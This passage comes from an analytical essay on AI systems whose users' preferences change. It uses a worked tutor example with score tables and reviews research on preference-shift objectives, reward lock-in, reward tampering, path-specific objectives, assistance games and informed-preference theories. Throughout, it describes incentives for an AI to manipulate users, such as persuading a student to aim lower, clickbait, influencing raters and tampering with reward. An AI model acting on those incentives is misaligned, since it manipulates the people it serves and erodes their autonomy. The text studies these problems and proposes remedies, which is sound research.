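The final objective scores all five lessons by the preferences Maya has at the end, including the first lesson, which she disliked at the time. Persuasion gets 30, practice 20 and answers 10. Persuasion would score highest even if there were only one lesson, because this objective counts only the preferences that the lesson produced. Carroll and colleagues describe it as giving "carte blanche" for influence.

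Four objectives lead the tutor to give Maya answers, but a small change to the example shows that their reasons differ. Suppose a good human teacher would get Maya interested in the subject after the second lesson if the tutor did nothing. Under the initial objective, the tutor would still give her answers to the end. The natural-shifts objective would use the novice's scores for two lessons and the engaged Maya's for the other three, so the tutor would switch to practice. It would also switch under the constrained objective, as long as its lessons didn't alter when she became engaged, and under the myopic objective once her tastes had changed. With any of these last three objectives, the tutor could therefore support a student's existing interest in the subject, but would do nothing to start it.

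The privileged objective favors practice only if the designer has already decided that the engaged Maya is the right judge, and it would favor persuasion if the designer had chosen the complacent Maya. Carroll and colleagues group attempts to correct for cognitive biases in people's preferences with this objective, because these attempts also select one reward function as the correct one.

A compromise between Maya's different selves also requires deciding how much weight each one gets. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of what her past, present and future selves value. If the novice and the engaged Maya each get half the weight and the complacent Maya gets none, practice and answers tie at half a point a lesson. Practice scores higher if the engaged Maya gets more than half,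 but Maya's ratings don't determine how much weight each self should get.

Real training methods resemble several of these objectives. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to the real-time objective. A tutor that collected a thumbs up or down after every reply and maximised the total would also resemble it. Standard RLHF resembles the final objective because people judge a response after reading it, but it also resembles the myopic objective because it looks only one response ahead. The therapy chatbot trained on Charlie's early preferences corresponds to the initial objective. These matches are loose, partly because they assume that the person giving feedback is also the user. If paid raters judge other people's conversations, the system's direct incentive is to influence the raters.

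### Adding up the scores of different selves

The real-time objective adds the novice's points to the complacent Maya's as if they were worth the same. Comparisons of responses can't show that they are, because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the gaps between scores. If we subtract 5 from every score the complacent Maya gives, including her score for doing nothing, the model still predicts the same choices from her. But persuasion would then gain only 1 point a lesson once she was complacent, its total would fall from 21 to 1, and the real-time objective would pick practice.

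The example avoids this by scoring inaction as zero in all three states. That is also an assumption, because it treats doing nothing as equally good for all three Mayas.

Carroll and colleagues show that a system that adds up scores in this way can act against a person's preference even when that preference never changes. In their example, someone scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in an ordinary state, and at 25 and 20 in an influenced state. She prefers inaction in both states. Yet a system that maximises the real-time total will influence her at every step except the last, because she scores everything higher in the influenced state. Similarly, a tutor could give Maya a daily pep talk that she always finds tiresome, because it puts her in a mood to rate the rest of the lesson generously.

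A defender of the real-time objective could reply that Maya is happier in that mood, and that a good tutor should care how she feels at the time. That argument would be reasonable if the scores measured happiness on a common scale, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that current reward-learning methods can provide one.

### Reward lock-in

Judging everything by Maya's initial preferences gives the tutor a standard it cannot change, but it can lead to reward lock-in, in which a system keeps a person at the preferences she had when someone measured them. Suppose an earlier tutor had talked Maya into aiming low, so that she arrives in September complacent. Under the initial objective, the tutor would then choose persuasion in every lesson. If a teacher later revived her interest, the tutor would talk her back down, because in September she would have given that a 6.

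Lock-in can also keep a person from discovering that they like something. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a human player in the cooking game *Overcooked*. At first the player enjoys only delivering finished soups, but each onion they put in a pot makes them enjoy handling onions more. A robot that maximised the player's initial reward function would have an incentive to stop them from ever handling an onion, even when using one would raise the score. A tutor with the same objective could have an incentive to keep exercises away from a student who might grow to like them.

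The same objective can also have the opposite effect. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant that maximises his initial reward function will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however unhappy he is. It changes his preferences to fulfil the ones he used to have. A student who has wanted to be a doctor since the age of eight might face the same problem.

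Google DeepMind's *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a milder form of lock-in across a population. Each simulated person has an assistant with an estimate M of that person's values V. At every step, the assistant moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V, while its influence pulls V a fraction α of the way towards M. If a person's values move steadily by v per step, the estimate eventually trails them by v/λ, and the pull back towards old values is αv/λ. Halving the assistant's update rate λ therefore doubles the pull.

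The model also contains "trust traps". People use an assistant more when it matches their current values, so use can stay high while both person and assistant become less suited to their circumstances. These results come from equations in which the strength of the pull is assumed, not measured. They suggest that a developer could reduce lock-in by updating the estimate faster. For a tutor, though, faster updating would help only if Maya's changes were ones it should follow. If the tutor had persuaded her into complacency, an up-to-date estimate would reflect that complacency.

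### How many lessons ahead the tutor plans

The real-time objective gives different results depending on its horizon, the number of lessons over which the tutor adds up the scores.

| Lessons | Answers | Practice | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | 21 |

Suppose first that the developer has ruled out persuasion. The tutor then gives answers if it plans for three lessons or fewer, and chooses practice if it plans for four or more. The first practice lesson scores 5 points less than giving answers would, and each later one scores 2 points more, so it takes three later lessons to make up the loss. If the tutor planned for only one evening at a time, it would never start practice.

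When persuasion is allowed, a longer horizon doesn't lead the tutor to choose practice. Persuasion overtakes giving answers at three lessons, one lesson earlier than practice would, and it beats practice at every horizon longer than one lesson. A developer who lengthened the horizon to get a tutor that invests in its students would get one that lowers their ambitions.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two cognitive states, where a person cannot return from the second to the first. If her best long-run average score after the change is higher than her best without it, the real-time objective will always create an incentive to cause the change when the horizon is long enough. The theorem applies equally whether the change makes a student engaged or complacent.

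A short horizon can encourage clickbait. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click has a strong incentive to use it, because clickbait reduces trust only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this problem. But a change that removes the incentive for clickbait may create an incentive to build habits that take weeks to form. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

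A developer may also be mistaken about how far ahead a system plans. Suppose the tutor chooses replies one at a time, always picking the one that a model predicts will lead to the highest satisfaction at the end of term, and the developer regularly refits the model to new data. Carroll and colleagues show that a recommender built this way will, if its predictions are accurate enough, converge on the policy it would have found by planning for the whole period. The tutor would therefore act as if it were planning for the full term, even though it would seem to be looking only one reply ahead.

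### Designs that remove the incentive to influence

Several researchers have tried to change what a system gains from influencing its user, without deciding which preferences are best. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied agents that can get more reward by interfering with the process that produces it, and described design principles that stop such interference from helping the agent towards its goal. In one of their designs, as Carroll and colleagues interpret it, the system judges the future by its current reward function and makes a new plan when that function changes. A tutor built this way would give Maya answers while she is a novice, because its plan would not take into account what she might prefer later. If a friend got her interested in maths, the tutor would switch to practice, whereas a tutor with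 the fixed initial objective would not.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a more general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. They would rather give an agent no systematic incentive to affect users' preferences than an incentive to encourage the "right" ones.

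The method begins with a diagram of causes and effects. A practice lesson might raise the tutor's reward along one path by improving Maya's algebra, and along another by making her enjoy practice and so rate it highly. The designer removes every path that runs through the delicate part. To score an action, the tutor calculates the reward it would bring if the delicate part were as it would have been under some default action, such as doing nothing. An agent that maximises this score has no incentive to control the delicate part, though it may still change that part as a side effect.

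For that reason, the method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to prove stability. Study habits may well not be stable in this sense, since a tutor could weaken them just by giving answers on request.

The score is also hard to calculate. Experiments cannot in general identify the effect of an action along selected paths, except for effects that take a single step. For Maya, the tutor would need to know how lessons would go if she had gained the skills from months of practice but her feelings about maths had developed as if she had never practised. No such student exists, so the developer has to rely on a causal model being right.

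If the designer treats Maya's preferences as delicate and uses inaction as the default, the tutor scores every lesson by the preferences she has as a novice, and it chooses to give her answers. That rules out teaching meant to give her a new value. A school that wants its students to come to enjoy mathematics wants the tutor to have an incentive to change their preferences, which this method removes. The method also cuts the path from skills to preferences, so the tutor wouldn't count even the enjoyment that comes from getting better at algebra.

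But the method could still allow some teaching if the designer treated algebra skill as an ordinary part of the world and rewarded it directly. The novice scores practice 5 points below answers, so a bonus of more than 5 points for the skill gained in each practice lesson would make the tutor choose practice, without giving it an incentive to change what she likes. This suits the cases of unwelcome effort and mistaken belief, in which Maya already wants the exam result. The designer still has to set the size of the bonus and can't derive it from Maya's ratings of lessons.

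Farquhar and colleagues relate their method to work by Armstrong and colleagues (2020) on agents that learn their reward function while they act. The goal in that work is a learning process that the agent cannot influence, so that its actions may reveal which reward function is right but not determine it. Under such a rule, a tutor could let Maya try a few exercises to find out whether she already likes them, but it could not count creating that liking as a success. With a real student, it would often be very hard to tell whether the exercises had revealed a liking or created it.

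### Giving every version of Maya a veto

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow some influence without choosing one version of the person as the judge. It requires a plan to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that the person would score the whole plan at least as highly as inaction in every reachable cognitive state. The plan must also be Pareto efficient among such plans, meaning that none of the others is better for some version of the person and worse for none. Each version compares plans only by her own scores, so the objective doesn't need a common scale.

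All three pure plans fail because each leaves someone worse off than inaction would. In the order novice, engaged and complacent, the totals are 10, −5 and 10 for answers, −15, 20 and −15 for practice, and −15, −25 and 30 for persuasion. The only plans that fill all five lessons and pass are three lessons of answers with two of practice, which scores 0, 5 and 0, and four of answers with one of practice, which scores 5, 0 and 5. Some plans with idle lessons also pass, but for each of them, a suitably weighted random choice between the two full plans would be better for all three Mayas.

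This is the only one of the eight objectives that introduces practice here without the designer choosing which version of Maya to favour. The tutor may use one practice lesson to make her engaged, but it has to give the novice enough of what she wants in return, as a human teacher might.

However, the objective ignores the order of the lessons, because each version of Maya judges all five. If a plan has a single practice lesson and it comes last, the scores Maya gives at the time add up to 5. If it comes first, she spends the other four lessons as an engaged student receiving answers she doesn't want, and her scores add up to −7. ParetoUD treats these plans as equally good, even though Maya would have been happier with no tutor than with the plan that puts practice first.

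Inaction always meets ParetoUD's first requirement, but it fails the second if another plan is better for some version of the person and worse for none, as one is here. So Kanwal and Tran's objection that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is not quite right. Their practical worry, that the objective would probably recommend inaction often in real cases, is well founded, and Carroll and colleagues raise it too. If the novice scored practice at −9 instead of −3, every plan except inaction would leave either her or the engaged Maya worse off. A student who hates exercises enough could therefore prevent the tutor from doing anything.

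The veto also extends to selves that only manipulation would create. The complacent Maya has a veto because the tutor could produce her, even if it never does. She makes no difference in this example, since she and the novice agree about answers and practice. In general, though, a new way to manipulate Maya could add another self with a veto, and a previously acceptable plan might then fail.

Kanwal and Tran propose to maximise an estimate of a person's well-being while limiting how the system may change her. They limit the total conflict over time between the layers of her preferences, and how much she would object to the outcome from her final state of mind. The tutor might stay within both limits while persuading Maya to aim lower. A student who wants less has less reason to feel torn about her exercises, and she may later be content with the change. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on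 manipulation and on distorted beliefs, and those would have to stop the tutor.

### What the model takes as given

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function the person could have and how each action changes her. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the objectives conflict even with perfect knowledge. The assumption is fair for that purpose, but a developer who wanted to use one of the objectives would also have to know how likely an action was to change the person. Suppose the tutor cannot use persuasion and can go back to giving answers if a practice lesson fails to engage Maya. Under the five-lesson real-time objective, practice is worth trying only if it has more than a 62.5% chance of engaging her.

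They also assume a meaningful inaction policy, and admit that this can be hard to specify. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction and call the choice somewhat arbitrary. For Maya, having no tutor could mean struggling alone, asking a teacher or using an ordinary chatbot. Treating chatbot use as inaction would change the ParetoUD result completely. If she would otherwise get five lessons' worth of answers from a chatbot, the novice's baseline rises from 0 to 10, and only a plan of giving answers reaches it. The tutor would then have to give her answers too, and would help her learn no more than the chatbot it was meant to improve on.

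The paper counts only the judgments a person would make in states she can actually reach, which leaves out those of an ideally informed Maya whom no series of lessons would produce. Its reward functions also score actions, not changes from one cognitive state to another, so they can't directly express a meta-preference such as Maya's wish that she enjoyed maths. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences in future work.

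A more basic problem would remain even with better measurements. The paper describes Bob, whom a recommender could turn into a conspiracy theorist. He scores this influence at −100 at first, but once it has worked, he scores more of it at +100. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. Like Bob, she scores the influence at −100 at first, while she is tired, and at +100 later, once she has energy. The two cases are mathematically identical, so any objective that uses only the states, actions, transitions and scores must treat them alike, even though many people would want the recommender to leave Bob alone and would be less sure about Diana.

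The same is true of the three Mayas. If we swapped the labels "practice" and "persuasion", and the labels "engaged" and "complacent", without changing any numbers, teaching her would be the best choice under the real-time and final objectives.

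## Inferring what a learner would want with better information

The engaged Maya and the complacent Maya can have identical numbers, but most people would trust the engaged one more, perhaps partly because she knows more. She has found out what practice does for her, while the complacent Maya may have a false idea of what she could achieve. This suggests that a tutor can refuse some of Maya's requests and still take its goals from her preferences, by aiming at her informed preference, or what she would want if she knew the relevant facts.

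Suppose Maya can prepare for the exam by memorising finished solutions or by practising. A pass is worth 100 to her, and the time and boredom of preparing count as −5 if she memorises and −20 if she practises. She thinks memorising gives her a 0.7 chance of passing and practice a 0.8 chance. She is right about practice, but memorising actually gives her a 0.4 chance.

| | Memorising | Practice |
|---|---|---|
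| With Maya's beliefs | 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65 | 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 |
| With the true chances | 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35 | 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 |

Maya asks for solutions to memorise, but if she knew the facts, she would prefer practice by 25 points. The value of a pass and the effort of studying are the same in both rows, so the tutor can claim to serve her aims when it steers her towards exercises. She would prefer practice even without knowing all the facts if her estimate for memorising dropped below 0.65, and one bad mock exam might be enough for that.

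The facts have to be about Maya herself, however. If 0.4 is the average for students like her, but her unusually good memory gives her a real chance of 0.7, then she was right. She has evidence about herself that the developer lacks, and experts also make mistakes about what works, as the Berlin researchers did about delaying access to a tutor. Her informed preference might also agree with her request. If the burden of practice were 50 for her instead of 20, she would still prefer memorising, by 35 to 30.

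### Assistance games

A tutor has to estimate what a pass is worth to Maya, and the best-known formal account of how a system might do this is the assistance game. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define it as a game between a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward. The reward function depends on a parameter θ, which might stand for the value Maya puts on a pass.

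Before play starts, θ is chosen at random. The human sees its value, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. In every round, both players see the current situation and choose an action. Both then receive the reward that θ assigns to the result, and each sees what the other did. The robot uses the human's action to update its estimate of θ before the next round.

In the paper's example, a human wants some mix of paperclips and staples, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ. She can make only two items, after which the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, and one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3 and acts on the average, 1/6. At that value, 90 staples are worth 75 and the mixed batch only 50, so the robot makes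 staples.

The human can also choose an action for what it will teach the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02 to her, and making one of each is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each would lead it to make the mixed batch, worth 50, so she does better by giving up 0.02 now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if the robot were not watching is not always the best way to show it what you want.

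A tutor that tracks its uncertainty about what Maya wants is better than one that fits a reward model once and then maximises it, because it has a reason to ask her questions and keep observing her. It also treats her requests as evidence about what she wants, so it need not obey every one.

But the human in this game has to know a lot. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call her a "full information agent" and use that property to make the game much faster to solve. Their method still works if she chooses imperfectly, as long as she knows her own reward function. The original game also assumes she knows how likely each action is to lead to each result. Maya, however, is wrong about memorising, and she may not know what she would enjoy.

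### When the learner is wrong about what works

Suppose the tutor starts by treating every value of a pass from 0 to 200 as equally likely. It has the true chances and the costs, and it sees Maya choose to memorise. The value it infers from her choice depends on what it assumes she believes.

| Assumption about Maya | Values of a pass that fit her choice | Average value | Practice, at the true chances | Memorising, at the true chances |
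|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the true chances | 0 to 37.5 | 18.75 | −5 | 2.5 |
| She thinks memorising gives her 0.7 | 0 to 150 | 75 | 40 | 25 |

If the tutor assumes that Maya knows the true chances, it infers that she hardly cares about passing, and helps her memorise. If it allows for her mistake, the same choice is compatible with her caring a lot, and the tutor recommends practice. The result also depends on the range of values the tutor initially considers possible for a pass. If the tutor had assumed that a pass was worth at most 60 to her, it would have learned nothing from her choice once it allowed for her mistake, and would have kept helping her memorise.

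Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a system that allows for a person's mistaken beliefs about the controls they are using. It first watches the person do tasks with known goals, and looks for beliefs about the controls that would make the person's actions close to the best available. When the person then does a task whose goal the system doesn't know, it uses those beliefs to infer the result they expect from their action, and picks the action that will actually produce it.

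The researchers tried this on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Their play best fit a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. When the system translated their commands, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

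They also agreed more strongly that they understood the game's physics (6.00, up from 4.58), even though the system had changed what their button presses did. That is fine if the aim is to land a spacecraft, but a tutor that worked around Maya's false belief in the same way would leave her still holding it when she has to sit the exam alone. Reddy and colleagues point to work closer to teaching, in which Rafferty and colleagues infer a student's misconceptions from her actions in settings such as educational games and use them to choose hints and feedback.

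Reddy and colleagues' method needs those tasks with known goals. In principle it could infer goals and beliefs together, but they found that this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn. A system that sees someone do only one task can explain any action by supposing that the person thinks it leads straight to the goal. Tan and colleagues cite a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as the hypothesis that people are trying to get what they least want. Maya could be choosing to memorise because she has a false belief, cares little about passing or strongly dislikes exercises.

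A tutor can ask her how likely she thinks she is to pass if she memorises. An answer of 0.7 would be better evidence of a mistaken belief than weeks of recorded clicks. The tutor would have to keep asking, because a good tutor will be changing her beliefs, whereas Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs stay the same.

### When the learner is still finding out what she likes

Maya may also be mistaken about her own tastes. If she has never tried a geometry puzzle, she can't be sure whether she would enjoy one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help someone in this position. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces a row of slot machines, or arms, that pay out at different unknown rates, and has to find a good one by trying them.

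In the assisted version, the human begins each round by requesting an arm, based on the rewards she has seen so far. The robot sees her request and pulls either that arm or a different one. She then sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward it produced. The robot never sees the reward, so it has to learn her preferences from her later requests.

The researchers simulated 50 rounds with four arms and five kinds of learner. They trained robots on different assumptions about the learner and measured how much each robot raised or lowered the learner's total reward. A learner who knew the best arm from the start would earn about 40 on average.

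| How the simulated human learns | Change if the robot models her learning correctly | Change if the robot assumes she already knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best arm so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays with an arm after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm in proportion to its chance of being best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
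| Favours arms that could plausibly be very good (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal plan (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

All but one kind of learner did worse with a robot that assumed they already knew their tastes than with no robot. Such a robot tends to repeat whatever the learner has asked for most often. If her first try at the best option happens to go badly, she stops asking for it, the robot stops offering it, and neither finds out that it was good. A tutor that made the same assumption could stop offering Maya geometry after one dull evening of it.

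The learner who stays with an arm after a win and switches after a loss gained most from help, although this strategy works poorly for someone playing alone. Her next request always shows whether the last arm gave a reward, so the robot can infer every reward. Similarly, a student who reacts plainly to each lesson may be easier to help than one who follows a subtle plan of her own.

In another version, the robot moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the human choose. It learned to try all the arms so that the human could form an opinion of each, then let her choose while it watched, and finally keep pulling the arm it thought she liked best. For Maya, that might mean a week of puzzles, proofs and timed drills that she didn't ask for, then a week of choosing for herself, then mostly what she chose. The tutor would override her early requests to discover her preferences.

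These results come from simulations with simple learning rules, and Chan and colleagues say they don't know how real people learn in such settings. A robot with the wrong model of how the human learned could also do harm. Encouragingly for designers, a robot trained on the first kind of learner in the table helped all the others except the near-optimal planner, whom no robot helped.

### A new value that looks like an old one

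In both the assistance game and the assistive bandit, what the system is trying to learn stays fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reward parameters "static", and the bandit's arms keep the same payout rates for all 50 rounds. Maya's choices can change as she learns, but neither model allows her values to change. If her values do change, the system has to treat that as evidence about what she valued from the beginning.

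Suppose the tutor offers Maya an optional puzzle every evening. The tutor assumes that she opens the puzzle 80% of the time if she enjoys maths and 20% of the time if she doesn't. It starts with even odds that she enjoys maths. Each puzzle she opens multiplies those odds by 4, and each one she skips divides them by 4.

Over ten evenings in autumn, Maya opens two puzzles and skips eight, which leaves the tutor's odds at 4,096 to 1 against her enjoying maths. During the winter, she comes to enjoy it. Over ten evenings in spring, she opens eight puzzles and skips two, and the odds return to even. The tutor is now completely unsure whether she enjoys maths, though it is obvious to anyone who has watched her recently. After ten more evenings like those, the odds are 4,096 to 1 in favour, but the tutor has also concluded that Maya enjoyed maths in September and that her refusals in autumn were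 flukes.

The delay is a minor problem, and a designer can shorten it by giving recent evenings more weight. The mistake about September is more serious if the tutor helped cause the change. The tutor's model can only discover existing preferences, so it would treat any preference the tutor created as one Maya already had. If the tutor had pushed her into extra maths against her wishes, it would infer that it had been giving her what she wanted all along. It would also infer that she had never wanted more than a bare pass, even if it had talked her into aiming for one.

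A designer could let θ change over time, so that the tutor represented Maya's autumn and spring preferences separately. The tutor would then have to decide which preferences count, a choice that fixing θ had seemed to avoid.

### Fully informed advisers

Some philosophers require more than knowledge of the relevant facts. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would make him worse, but clear liquids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of his body and circumstances and reasons without error. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want.

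Lonnie-Plus's role as an adviser matters because a fully informed Maya would already know the syllabus and have no use for exercises. If the tutor gave Maya whatever her informed version would choose for herself, it would give her no exercises. The tutor has to infer what the informed Maya would want for the actual Maya, who can't yet factorise a quadratic.

Full and vivid knowledge might also change what Maya cares about. The informed Maya would know what it is like to enjoy a proof, and might then want the actual Maya to learn to enjoy proofs. So Railton's adviser might be able to offer guidance about new values, which we can't get from her informed preferences if we hold her basic aims fixed.

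Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is more ambitious still. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The last condition gives weight to meta-preferences, so if Maya wished she enjoyed maths, that wish would count. He meant the idea as a goal for a very powerful AI acting for humanity as a whole, which would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed.

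Carroll and colleagues class this as a privileged objective because the designer has to choose the idealisation. Tan and colleagues add that it is far from clear how to put it into practice.

A deeper objection is that there may be no single informed person to ask. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that to compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what living each one is like. Suppose Maya could become a mathematician or a historian who never thinks about maths. If the adviser experiences one life after the other, her memory of the first will affect how the second feels, so the order may decide which she prefers. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end, she will have two sets of impressions, formed when she had different standards. She may not be able to combine them into one ranking.

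In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati objected that taking in so much information would change the adviser's character and concerns. Maya could reasonably ask why she should listen to someone so unlike her. An adviser who has lived many lives might find a sixteen-year-old's wish to pass an exam and see her friends trivial.

A defender of Railton can answer part of this objection by pointing out that the adviser's own tastes don't matter. Her job is to say what would be good for Maya, just as a doctor with no interest in sport can still advise an athlete about her knee. This reply works if the adviser takes Maya's aims as given. It is much weaker if the adviser has to decide which aims Maya should have, because she then has to rely on some of her own values, which the information may have changed.

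Another reply is to require less information. Maya doesn't need to live as a mathematician to learn that memorising gives her a 0.4 chance of passing. A well-informed friend could tell her in a minute, and she would still be recognisably herself. This seems right, but it makes the method work by going back to the ordinary informed preference.

A defender could also accept that there are several informed Mayas and have the system act only where they agree. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson made a similar suggestion in 2013, that a kind of parliament could replace the single ideal adviser. The informed Mayas would probably agree that Maya shouldn't waste her evenings on a method that doesn't work. They would be much less likely to agree on whether she should come to love mathematics, since some of them love it and others would rather have had the time for history. A voting rule could still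 produce a decision, but the designer would have to choose the rule.

### Options the learner has no concepts for

A person's informed preference also depends on whether she could understand the options and still be the same sort of person. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores this through invented memoirs of humans who serve ants. He defines alignment as the humans doing what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts, because people usually think about AI alignment this way.

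In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, which an ant could not ask for, so they can only watch when colonies start dying. In a later one, they understand the fungus responsible but may take only actions that the ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its nest but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

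The last memoir drops this restriction. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It has concluded that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed, though this was controversial within the Council. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants would have to be different from what they are to understand the options. If the Council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting largely on its own view of what is good for ants.

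Conitzer is writing about AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, and he accepts that with more modest systems, people might still usefully weigh in on decisions. Maya's tutor is one of these more modest systems. Unlike the ants, Maya can also learn the concepts she lacks, and helping her do so is much of a tutor's job. In September, she can't say whether she wants to appreciate an elegant proof, because she has never seen one and has only a vague idea of what "elegant" could mean here. She might be able to say by June.

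A milder version of the problem remains, because by the time Maya can answer in June, nine months of maths have already changed her. If the tutor offered only what she could recognise as help in September, it would mostly offer worked solutions and better marks. If it offered more because she would want it once she understood, it would be relying on a judgement that she can't yet make or check.

### Which cases better information settles

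The tutor can test its estimate when the learner has a mistaken belief. It can show Maya her mock exam results after a week of memorising and after a week of practice, then see which method she chooses. If she switches to practice, the estimate was probably right. If she still memorises, the tutor may have misjudged how much she values passing or how much she dislikes exercises. A developer could also give the true figures to a random sample of students and use their choices to predict what the others would want. But if the explanation is short, the tutor might as well give it to everyone.

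A tutor that knows Maya's informed preference still has to decide how to act on it. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred, including telling him about box B, handing it to him, destroying box A, secretly moving the diamond, and letting him make his mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. All of these are based on the same fact about what Fred wants, but he would probably thank his helper for some and resent others.

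When Maya avoids practice because the effort is unwelcome, she already has the facts. She knows that memorising gives her a 0.4 chance of passing the exam, and at nine in the evening she memorises anyway. Suppose that at that hour she gives the exam only 30% of its usual value of 100, but counts the effort of studying in full. Practice is then worth 0.8 × 30 − 20 = 4 to her, and memorising is worth 0.4 × 30 − 5 = 7. When she plans Thursday's work on Sunday, she gives both the exam and the effort their full weight, and prefers practice by 60 to 35.

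A tutor that saw only her Thursday evenings couldn't tell this Maya from one who values a pass at 30 all week. The tutor could tell them apart by their Sunday plans, because the other Maya would plan to memorise. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used similar reasoning in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). If someone takes a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid passing a doughnut shop, a system can infer that doughnuts tempt her and that she would rather not give in.

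So inference can reveal that Maya has two conflicting wants. Calling what she wants on Thursday a bias gives authority to what she wants on Sunday, which is probably fair here, especially if she says on both days that she wishes she would stick to her plan. But people also make plans that are too harsh. If Maya had planned four hours of algebra every evening and then stopped after two, her judgement on Thursday might be better, because she could feel how tired she was. She isn't misinformed about the exam on either day, so correcting her beliefs won't settle which want to follow.

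Information can still help when the school wants Maya to value something new. She may think that people who like maths are born that way, or that everyone who studies it becomes an accountant, and a tutor can correct those beliefs. She might then want what the school wants. If she doesn't, the tutor could try to predict what she would say after an experience that changed both what she knew and what she cared about. It might predict that she would be glad to love maths if she came to love it, and equally glad to have spent the time on history if she didn't.

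## Consent and later approval when the learner cannot judge the result in advance

A system has less need to predict what would make someone glad if she has asked for the change herself. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her health assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to order fast food anyway.

Both instructions are stated preferences, and when instructions conflict, the usual rule is to follow the latest. That rule would make Alice's first instruction useless, because she gave it to stop the assistant from following the second.

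### A request to be refused

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of meta-preferences, or desires about one's own desires, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He pointed out that someone may want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. His example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want to take the drug.

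Alice's request is similarly ambiguous. She might want to stop craving burgers, or only to stop giving in. In the second case, an AI health coach can refuse her order or suggest another meal she likes, but it has no permission to put her off burgers, which she may still hope to enjoy on her birthday. Charlie might likewise ask his therapy chatbot to challenge him whenever he expects the worst, without asking it to make him a more cheerful person.

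A meta-preference can also be a bad guide. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and that it is unclear why it should have more authority than the desire it is about. A person with anorexia may sincerely wish that she never wanted food. An AI coach that always sided with the meta-preference would help her starve, so its developer has to decide which of her desires it should serve, using medical knowledge and some view of what is good for her.

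Alice has also made an advance commitment, a decision to restrict her own later choices. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas while the Sirens sing. Some people with bipolar disorder sign directives asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. In both cases, the person predicts their later objection and asks others in advance to disregard it.

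When Alice asks for a burger late on a Friday night, she is probably doing what she predicted. But if her doctor has since told her to gain weight quickly, she has a reason she did not foresee, and the assistant has little ground for refusing.

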